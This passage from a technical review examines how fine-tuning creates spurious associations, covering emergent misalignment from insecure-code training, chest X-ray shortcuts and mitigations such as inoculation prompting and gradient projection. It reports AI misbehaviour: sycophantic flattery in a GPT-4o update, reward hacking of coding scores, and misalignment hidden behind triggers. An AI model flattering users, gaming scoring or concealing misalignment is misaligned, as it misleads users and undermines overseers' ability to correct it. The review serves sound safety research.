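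In the injection experiment, the misalignment rate rose with the amount added, from 0.0% through 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers were coherent. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model only while it was answering reduced misalignment by about a third. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it, although removing it at that stage may have been a weaker intervention.

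Blocking a weight update is a much weaker restriction than removing an activation, which could explain the null result for the weight gradient. Blocking stops the trained matrices from learning to write directly into the subspace, but it leaves in place whatever the pretrained layers already write there and does not prevent later layers from producing the same activations indirectly. Suppose a later layer adds 2q to the persona direction whenever the activation in some other direction is q. Training can then strengthen the persona by 2 by raising q by 1, and this update has no component in the blocked subspace. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so the difference between 0.0% and 26.6% cannot be attributed solely to intervening on activations rather than weights.

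Attempts to edit the subspace out of the weights after training also failed. After one such edit, the model became misaligned again at the same injected dose as before, and about 97% of the newly extracted persona subspace lay in the space the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf tried only one way of translating activation directions into weight directions, so another might have worked.

Models trained on different subjects changed in similar ways. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports produced activation shifts with a sharing score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight updates of the same kind. This supports the idea that a single structure underlies what the model learned from each narrow dataset, at least in this model.

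The main weakness is that removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour the model was being trained on, as adherence to the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that cannot learn to give bad advice in one field has no narrow lesson to generalise, so the 0.0% does not show that the subspace connects narrow and broad misbehaviour. Nadaf also measured adherence with the same alignment grades as broad misalignment, so the two results are not independent. The removal may instead have taken away the capacity to represent any bad character, and Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations.

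The study also has a single author and covers one model, one family and one fine-tuning method. The model had already had assistant training, so the study cannot establish whether the subspace came from pretraining. Nadaf does cite Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who removed a persona direction while training two models of other sizes and also saw misalignment fall.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning changes more than speaker features outside the training topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others had learned to hide a secret word or to give harmful advice. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer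 activations at each of the first five tokens.

When the researchers translated these averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. Adding the difference to a model's activations exaggerated the effect of the training. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A language-model agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only send the models 50 prompts.

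Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. If every text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, just as updates reinforce a tone that all the target answers share. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along the trace with its value in the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace came from overfitting.

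Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts weakened the trace considerably, and adding 80,000 brought steered answers close to normal. But the added texts also made models learn the intended facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training on chat data left little or no trace, so the effects of ordinary fine-tuning probably spread less than they do in experiments on narrowly trained models.

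Models trained on false facts about cakes also have a trace of their training topic, so such a trace is not enough to explain emergent misalignment. It does show that a fine-tuned model can carry a property of its training data into contexts where the property is irrelevant, because nothing in the data limited the property to relevant contexts.

### Spurious association or reasonable inference

On one reading, emergent misalignment is a spurious association, like the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds. The training data contains insecure code and signs of a malicious speaker together, with no examples that separate them. Gradient descent strengthens both because both lower the loss, and the model then acts like a malicious speaker in unrelated conversations.

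Alternatively, the model may be making a reasonable inference about who wrote the data. People who slip vulnerabilities into other people's code are probably untrustworthy in other ways. To illustrate how quickly such evidence could accumulate, suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious writer is initially 10,000 times less likely than a careful one, and that 50% of the malicious writer's answers contain a vulnerability, compared with 5% of the careful writer's. Each vulnerable answer then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After four such answers the two writers are equally likely, and after six the malicious one is 100 times more likely. If the user has asked for vulnerable code for a course, both writers would supply it, so the odds do not change.

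The educational control is the best evidence for the inference reading, but it changes the requests as well as the evidence about intent. The model might therefore learn to write insecure code when a course is mentioned and leave its other answers alone. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows how much context matters. The study first trained models to respond under a particular instruction, such as one that sets up a "Playful Mentor", much as they would by default. It then taught them a target behaviour under that instruction. In all nine conditions, the behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first stage. The models may have inferred that the same speaker answers with and without the instruction, but the result would also follow if training spreads further between contexts with similar representations.

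Nadaf argues that his results favour inference over an accumulation of side effects, because the connection exists before training and depends on a specific subspace. Both findings would also be expected from a spurious association with a speaker the model already represents. They are evidence against a different claim, that the broad change in behaviour results from many unrelated weight changes.

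He also argues that the same amount of bad data does more harm when spread across four fields, as would be expected if each field provides fresh evidence about the author. After mixed training, the log-probability of misaligned answers rose by 12.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than when he trained the fields separately and merged the results. But M, which also takes the aligned answers into account, rose by 9.2 less. After mixed training, 26.9% of graded answers were misaligned, compared with 15.4% after training on single fields, a difference that could be due to chance.

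Other evidence fits poorly with the explanation that the model infers malice from its training data. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2025 report of emergent misalignment after training on purely aesthetic preferences, and unusual taste is hardly evidence of malice. DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen about 1,000 vulnerable answers by step 8 without becoming significantly misaligned, whereas a person weighing the same evidence would have reached a conclusion much earlier. This delay is only weak evidence against that explanation, because gradient descent may update more slowly than a person would.

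To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change what the data implies about its author while keeping the requests and answers the same. They could first use separate documents to teach a model that an automatic tool had inserted the vulnerabilities into a certain collection of code, and then fine-tune it on that collection. Broad misalignment should largely disappear if the model infers the author's character, but mostly remain if training merely strengthens whatever accompanies insecure code. Nadaf ran a partial version of this test by adding an instruction that made the bad behaviour unsurprising, an approach known as inoculation prompting. The instruction reduced the first training step's push towards misaligned answers about ten times as much as a scrambled instruction of the same length did. This result favours the inference explanation, but he did not train the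 models to the end to see whether their answers changed.

A developer who wants a model to write vulnerable code for testing, and to behave well otherwise, gets the wrong result whether the model is making an inference about the speaker or has learned an association. The link between the task and the speaker is spurious for that developer because it doesn't carry over to the developer's setting, even if the model had good grounds for it in its pretraining data. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Explaining the data should be enough to block an inference, while an association would call for examples in which the same speaker writes insecure code and gives good advice.

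## Observations of models trained on naturally collected data

Researchers chose the spurious feature in the Waterbirds dataset and the narrow subject in the insecure-code experiments. When a model learns from data collected for ordinary purposes, nobody knows in advance which irrelevant features predict the answers. Researchers have to notice a failure or search the model's weights, and then trace what they find to its cause.

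### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network that works at one hospital also works at another. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on chest X-rays. The study's 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, and its pneumonia labels included cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

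Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. In about 73% of the pairs used to compute the combined AUC, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH, so the network can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

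A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most other regions were also enough to identify the NIH. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from those of its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. Zech and colleagues did not know why until they looked through the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

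To test whether the pneumonia network used such differences, they drew five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals combined | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
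| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on new images from the same two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the hospital cue inflated the scores at those two hospitals. The evidence that the cue made the network worse elsewhere is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap. The network trained on both hospitals at their natural rates of pneumonia scored slightly higher in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on only Mount Sinai (0.756) or only the NIH (0.725), though the difference could be due to chance.

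### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the positive images in the training data usually came from one source and the negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly, as in a planted-correlation experiment with no conflicting examples.

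DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical dataset from 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks fine-tuned on this dataset did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original ones produced a similar drop, even though the positive and negative training images came from the same region. To check whether the two datasets simply defined the disease differently, they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained.

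To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the network's output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. They then swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive and a negative image. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The swap shows that the network used the marker in these two images, which a saliency map alone cannot show.

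A network that scores well on images from a new hospital may still be relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals. If either is linked with COVID-19 at both the training and the test hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the external test. They conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but they measured only the half of the performance that failed to transfer, and it is uncertain how much of the rest also came from shortcuts.

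The harm to patients was probably small. The Allen School (2021), the three researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the criticised models, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

Later work suggests that data quality matters a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. More recent models can still perform worse on new images. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues describe a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC was 0.76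 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set covers a longer period of the pandemic, so changes in the patients or the disease, rather than a shortcut, may explain the drop.

### Word overlap in language inference

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed a test that exposed the overlap problem Lovering and colleagues later set out to explain. They studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another, and suspected that the models simply answered "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

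The usual training data, a crowdsourced collection called MNLI, supports this rule. It contains 2,158 pairs with complete overlap in which the answer is "yes" and only 261 in which it isn't. Of those 261, 133 have a negation such as "not" in the first sentence only. A model can get these right by learning that such a negation signals a contradiction, while still applying the overlap rule to other sentences. That leaves at most 128 pairs, about 5% of those with complete overlap, that clearly contradict the rule.

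Following the overlap rule would hardly lower a model's score on an ordinary MNLI test set, so McCoy and colleagues built their own test set, HANS. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Overlap gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. On the other half, four models that did well on the MNLI test set mostly scored below 10%, whereas guessing would give 50%.

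BERT, the only pretrained language model of the four, did somewhat better than the others on many of these pairs. Its accuracy was 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on pairs where the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first. All four models date from 2016 to 2019, and current language models may do much better.

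McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the training data, because BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks. The model's design also mattered, since a model that receives each sentence as a grammatical tree did markedly better on some kinds of sentence pair than two other models trained on the same data. MNLI therefore contains some evidence against the overlap rule, but not every model uses that evidence.

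### Searching the weights for unknown cues

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, proposed a method called BEE for finding spurious associations. Researchers don't need to suspect a particular association beforehand, as they did with HANS, or collect images from other hospitals, as they did in the X-ray studies. BEE relies on models such as CLIP, which represent images and phrases in the same space, so the weights for a class can be compared directly with the representation of a phrase such as "firemen".

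BEE trains a readout on frozen representations. The initial weights for each class are the model's representation of the class name, and training then moves them. Meanwhile, a captioning model describes the training images and a keyword extractor collects phrases from the captions. A language model, a dictionary of word relations or both remove the phrases that refer to the classes themselves. BEE scores each remaining phrase c for each class k as

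s(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min_j w_j · M(c),

where w_k is the trained weight vector for class k, M(c) is the representation of the phrase, and the minimum is over all classes. A phrase scores highly if it matches the weights for one class much better than those for the class it fits least. BEE then sorts the phrases by score and cuts the list where the curve falls furthest below a straight line between its ends.

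On Waterbirds, BEE recovered the known shortcut, with phrases such as "forest floor" for landbirds and "swimming in the water" for waterbirds. On CelebA, it linked "man" and "hat" with non-blonde hair. Păduraru and colleagues also applied BEE to CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and discouraging reliance on the cues it found improved worst-group accuracy. In medical notes about chest X-rays, the phrase "chest examination" counted towards "no finding", probably because notes on healthy patients often mention the examination and little else. The effect was small, as adding the phrase to every note lowered the share of abnormal notes the classifier recognised by 2.2 percentage points.

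The largest effects appeared on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Păduraru and colleagues chose three cues and, for each, used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the cue. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the descriptions.

| Animal | Added cue | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Wrong class suggested by the cue |
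|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck (93.4% of answers) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword (36.6%) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster (37.2%) |

The peafowl result is the most convincing because nearly all the misclassified pictures were labeled as fire trucks, as predicted, even though they contained no fire truck. For the Bernese mountain dog, more than half of the pictures with shrimp were classified as neither the dog nor a lobster. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from adding any plate of food to the picture, and there was no comparison with an unrelated object. It is also debatable whether shrimp is irrelevant to lobsters.

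The size of the effect depends on the pictures. In a smaller test with 40 images from ChatGPT-4o, the firemen lowered accuracy on peafowl from 100% to 50%. Păduraru and colleagues report similar results for news photographs. Both drops are much smaller than the drop to 5.3%.

They also showed the same pictures to many other ImageNet classifiers. All but one recognised every peafowl when there were no firemen in the picture. With firemen, AlexNet, a network from the early 2010s, recognised 4.6% and an older version of ResNet-50 recognised 30.1%. Newer weights for the same ResNet-50 raised this to 80.1%. They compared older and newer standard weights for 24 architectures, and the newer weights did better on these pictures in every case. One large vision transformer, ViT-H/14, recognised 99.4%. The association is common among networks trained on ImageNet, but better training can nearly eliminate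 its effect on this test.

### Excessive agreement in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's fullest explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, decided two days later that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

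OpenAI produces such updates by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also used fresher data and changed how the model uses memory, among other changes.

OpenAI knew first-hand what it had changed and which tests it had run. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model anyway. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would score well on those.

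OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its early assessment is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have produced the sycophancy. It believes that these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It found that memory sometimes made the problem worse, but found no evidence of a general effect. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said more simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

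The following invented numbers illustrate the proposed mechanism. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one under the primary signal, but 0.3 higher under user ratings. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the agreeable answer's total is 0.05 lower, and training discourages agreement. At 50%, its total is 0.05 higher, and training makes agreement more common. The two answers score equally at 40%, so a modest change in the weights can make training reinforce a habit it would otherwise suppress.

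Restoring the old version brought back the more balanced behaviour, which is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change. OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the user ratings and compare the two models to establish that the ratings were responsible, and it does not report doing so.

### Inherited or learned in fine-tuning

To rely on a spurious cue, a network must represent the cue and connect that representation to the answer, and it can learn to do these at different stages of training. ImageNet has no labels for pneumonia, so the network of Zech and colleagues must have learned during fine-tuning that Mount Sinai's markings predict pneumonia. The features it used to recognise the markings may well have come from pretraining.

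DeGrave and colleagues also trained two simpler models on the X-rays. One was AlexNet, trained from random weights, and the other was a new readout on frozen ImageNet features. Neither transferred better to other hospitals than the fully fine-tuned network. A network can therefore learn hospital-specific cues without pretraining, or without changing a pretrained representation. In the HANS study, the three models that were not pretrained language models relied on overlap at least as much as BERT in most cases, so pretraining was not necessary for that shortcut, though it may still have contributed to BERT's use of it.

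The origin of an association is harder to identify for CLIP, because its pretraining already connects images with class names. CLIP's representations of "fire truck" and "firemen" probably resembled each other before BEE's training began. BEE ranks phrases by the final weights, so a high score may partly reflect this initial resemblance. Scoring phrases by how much the weights changed during training would isolate what the new data added.

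Păduraru and colleagues suspect that the cues come more from the fine-tuning data than from the pretrained model, since classifiers trained on ImageNet without CLIP are also affected, but they acknowledge that separating the two sources remains an open problem. Their results also contain evidence that the pretrained model plays a role. A ViT-H/14 with frozen features and only a new ImageNet readout recognised 99.7% of the peafowl with firemen, whereas the CLIP readout, also trained on ImageNet, recognised 5.3%. The comparison is somewhat biased against CLIP, because the researchers picked the cue by examining CLIP's readout, but the ImageNet labels alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

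The same set of classifiers includes six pretrained networks in two versions, one with all weights fine-tuned on ImageNet and one with only a new readout trained. When firemen were in the picture, the fully fine-tuned version was more accurate on peafowl for four of the six networks. When shrimp and pasta were in the picture, the version with only a new readout was more accurate on the dog for five of the six. Changing the representation therefore didn't consistently strengthen or weaken reliance on these cues.

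OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The update may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency. Outsiders cannot trace where that tendency began, because they have neither the pretraining data nor the intermediate versions of the model. The origin matters because cleaning the fine-tuning data will not remove an inherited association whose cue never appears in that data.

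These cases also don't show how common such associations are. Researchers examined the X-ray and inference models because they already suspected a problem. Păduraru and colleagues tested three cues on ImageNet after a search that began with 368,170 candidate phrases. A fair estimate would need a random sample of fine-tuned models and of the cues in their data, including the many cues that have no effect.

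## Interventions: blocking or removing a learned association

In the gradient equations, a spurious feature grows only while it is active, covaries with the residual, and can reach the output through trainable weights. Removing any of these conditions should weaken the association, so each intervention is both a test of the mechanism and a possible remedy.

### Balancing the examples

The oldest remedy is to change the data, or its weighting, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Suppose the two-weight model is trained on equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting examples. The label times the spurious feature then averages zero, so a first step with η = 4 raises the core weight to 1.0 and leaves the spurious weight at zero. Every example now has a margin of 0.5, so the model classifies them all correctly after one step instead of 22. Keeping the original data and multiplying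 the loss on each conflicting example by 19 gives the same result.

Giving rare examples more weight works less well in large networks, because they can memorise those examples. Once a network has fitted the waterbirds on land, their residuals are close to zero, so multiplying them has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group, and found large gains only when they also used a strong penalty on the network's parameters or stopped training early.

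Balancing also requires someone to label the groups. In 2021, Liu and colleagues proposed *Just Train Twice*, which treats a first model's mistakes as the conflicting examples and gives them more weight when training a second model. In the two-weight model, a first run of six steps misclassifies exactly the conflicting examples. After 22 steps it misclassifies nothing, so the second run would have no examples to emphasise. Weighting the conflicting examples by a factor of 19 brings the long-run spurious weight to zero, but a factor of 50 brings it to about −0.48, so the model would rely on the feature in reverse. Developers still need some examples with group labels to choose the length of the first run and the weighting factor.

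### Retraining only the readout

To test whether fine-tuning erases the core feature from the representation, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) froze a network trained on skewed data and trained only a new last layer on a small balanced set. Worst-group accuracy rose to about the level of methods that train the whole network for robustness. Izmailov and colleagues used the same procedure to get their improvement on Waterbirds. A new last layer cannot recover a feature that has been erased, so the networks had encoded the birds well enough, and the original last layer had made too little use of that information.

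Izmailov and colleagues also compared representations from ordinary training with those from methods designed for robustness, and found them similarly good once each had a new readout. The choice of architecture and pretraining mattered more, which suggests that much of the useful information about the core feature came from pretraining.

The repair is often incomplete. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's hybrid networks, a clean readout removed about two-thirds of the additional errors on Waterbirds, and the rest came from earlier layers. The method is also hard to apply to a chatbot that has learned a harmful persona, because the chatbot's last layer scores every possible next token rather than the two answers of a bird classifier, and the same tokens appear in good and bad advice.

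### Asking for the unwanted trait

A developer can also keep the training answers the same and change the prompts. In 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues published separate papers on this method, called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, such as writing insecure code, during fine-tuning and removes it when using the model. The trait then appears less often than after ordinary training on the same answers.

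The residual may explain this. In an invented example, the log-odds of a harmful answer are −5 under an ordinary prompt, a probability of 0.7%, and the instruction adds 8 to them.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at the start of training | −5 | 3 |
| Residual at the start | 0.993 | 0.047 |
| Rise needed to reach log-odds of 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Probability of a harmful answer afterwards, ordinary prompt | 98% | 1.8% |

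The last figure is right only if the whole rise carries over to ordinary prompts. The instruction already makes the harmful answer likely, so the gradient should do little to strengthen a general tendency towards harm.

On this account, an instruction that does not make the trait more likely should have little effect. Nadaf's comparison with a scrambled instruction is consistent with this, though it covered only the first training step. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran the full training, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. They presented the code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. With this framing, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and from 4.3% to 1.0% in a version of the model without assistant training. The shift of the activations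 towards a misaligned persona also nearly disappeared.

The narrow behaviour also weakened, with the insecure share of coherent code answers falling from 27.8% to 9.7%. The account predicts this, since the instruction explains both the insecure code and the malice, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants insecure code without asking for it.

Anthropic reported a more favourable result in late 2025, from reinforcement learning in coding environments that it uses for production training. A model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of completing the tasks, and then became misaligned in other settings. When the training prompts presented such exploits as acceptable, the model still learned them but did not become misaligned elsewhere. Reinforcement learning, too, can therefore teach a narrow habit without causing broader misalignment.

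Drake and Eberstadt also measured whether the persona reduces the training loss, as the explanation requires. They moved the original model's activations along the persona direction and recorded the slope of the loss. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, so the persona made those answers more probable. A random direction gave a slope of about zero. On secure code, the slope for the persona direction was −0.37, although training on secure code did not cause misalignment. Most of the slope on insecure code is therefore unrelated to malice, and only the difference of 0.15 supports the explanation. Measuring the slope again with the security framing would be a better test, because the framing should remove that difference.

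An inoculated model may also still show the trait when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues that found that changing the training context can hide misalignment behind such triggers. In the example above, the trained model still has log-odds of 4 when the instruction is present, which a test using only ordinary prompts would miss.

### Removing a direction from the activations

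In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers first use a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis to look for directions in the model's activations that seem to represent an unwanted concept. They then remove those directions from the activations on every forward pass during fine-tuning, but not when they test the model. If the broad misalignment depends on learning through these directions, this should prevent it.

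For a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.5% with directions of variation and to 2.4% with an autoencoder. The share of vulnerable code on the training task also fell, from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3% respectively, so the model learned that task moderately less well. Drake and Eberstadt obtained a similar result in Qwen2.5-32B with a single persona direction taken from misaligned answers. Deleting it reduced misalignment to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they deleted a random direction. The two versions wrote insecure code at similar rates, 8.0% and 10.4%, but each result comes from one training run.

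Deleting the persona direction from the activations stops changes along it from reaching the next layer, so the gradient has no component along that direction. Steering away from the persona only subtracts a fixed amount of the direction, so the gradient along it still passes through. If the persona lowers the loss, training can compensate by producing more of it.

Suppose the loss is lowest with 2 units of the persona, and the model starts with none. The table shows where training would end in this simplified case.

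| Treatment during training | Persona the model learns to produce | Persona after the treatment stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 4 units | 6 | 6 |
| Add 2 units | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the direction | 0 | 0 |

Drake and Eberstadt observed the compensation in a 7-billion-weight model when training on bad medical advice updated all its weights. Steering away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, while steering along random directions resulted in 15.5% to 19.4%. Adding the persona during training has the opposite effect, and Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as a way to prevent a model from acquiring a trait. The method resembles inoculation but uses a vector instead of an instruction.

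Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the failure of steering that removing a persona direction helps with covertly harmful data, such as insecure code, and can backfire with openly harmful data, such as bad advice. Whether the direction is subtracted or deleted seems to explain the results better. Nadaf deleted his persona subspace while training on bad advice and saw no misalignment afterwards, although the model also failed to learn the advice. Comparing deletion and subtraction on the same data and model would distinguish between the two explanations.

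Deletion can also fail if the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour. Nadaf cites two earlier methods that penalised misalignment features or trait directions without deleting them. In one, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data, and in the other, training encoded the trait along different directions.

### The three assumptions behind GRASP

Deleting a direction from the activations also removes any legitimate use the model made of it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that a method should block only the reliance that fine-tuning adds. Their method, GRASP, does this by changing the gradient. It also searches the weights for the spurious factor, so nobody has to name it beforehand.

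A weight matrix can be written as a sum of pairs of directions, using the singular value decomposition. For a weight update,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each term responds to the direction v in the layer's input and writes the direction u in its output. The singular value σ gives the strength of the term, and the terms run from the strongest to the weakest.

GRASP makes three assumptions about how each example's gradient divides into a spurious part and a task part. The first is that the spurious part has the same pair of directions for every example and differs only in size. If every answer in a dataset has a malicious tone, for instance, each one would push the matrix towards responding to the same signal and producing the same tone. The spurious part for example i is then αᵢuvᵀ, where u and v are the shared directions and αᵢ is positive.

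The second assumption is that the task is varied, so its average gradient spreads evenly over many pairs. Insecure code, for example, can contain database injection flaws, hard-coded passwords or weak encryption, and each type of flaw would contribute its own pair. The rest of the task gradient varies randomly between examples and averages out.

Finally, the spurious part must be large compared with the task part. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds because the pretrained model does not predict that every coding answer will come from a malicious writer, so the residual is large, while the model can already do much of what writing code requires.

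Over N examples, the spurious parts add up along one pair, the average task gradient adds up over r pairs, and the random part grows only with the square root of N. The strongest pair in the update should therefore be close to the spurious one. If α is the average strength of the spurious part and m the total size of the average task gradient, the theorem gives

|u₁·u| × |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2m/(α√r) − a term that shrinks as 1/√N.

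A value of 1 means a perfect match. With α = 2, m = 1 and r = 25, the guaranteed match is 0.8 for a large dataset. If r = 1, the guaranteed match is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a task that needs only one kind of change.

The derivation treats the update as a sum of gradients in fixed proportions. This holds for a single step of plain gradient descent, but residuals change over a long run. A persona that the model learns quickly stops producing large gradients, so how unexpected it was at first need not determine its share of the final update. The algebra also treats spurious and intended factors alike. If a developer wanted a model to always answer in French, that consistent and unexpected change might well produce the strongest pair. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise developers to inspect the directions before removing them.

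### The projection and its results

The developer first fine-tunes the model normally, takes the strongest pair from each matrix's update and discards the rest of that training. A second run starts again from the pretrained weights. At every step, it replaces the gradient g for each matrix with

g − (u₁ᵀgv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, the input and output directions are both (1, 0), and the gradient has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The projection changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the other three entries unchanged. The pretrained weight in that position does not change, so the model keeps any association it already had between the two directions. The extra run roughly doubles the amount of training.

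Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained with LoRA on insecure code. They also tried gradient projection with a direction taken from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. The table shows misalignment among coherent answers and the share of vulnerable code on the training task. That share was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

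| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, about 2 passes | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Gradient projection, activation direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, activation direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Three passes of GRASP removed the observed misalignment while keeping 97% of the increase in vulnerable code. Concept ablation only partly separated the two. If all 800 test answers count, finding no misaligned answers is still consistent with a true misalignment rate of up to about 0.4%.

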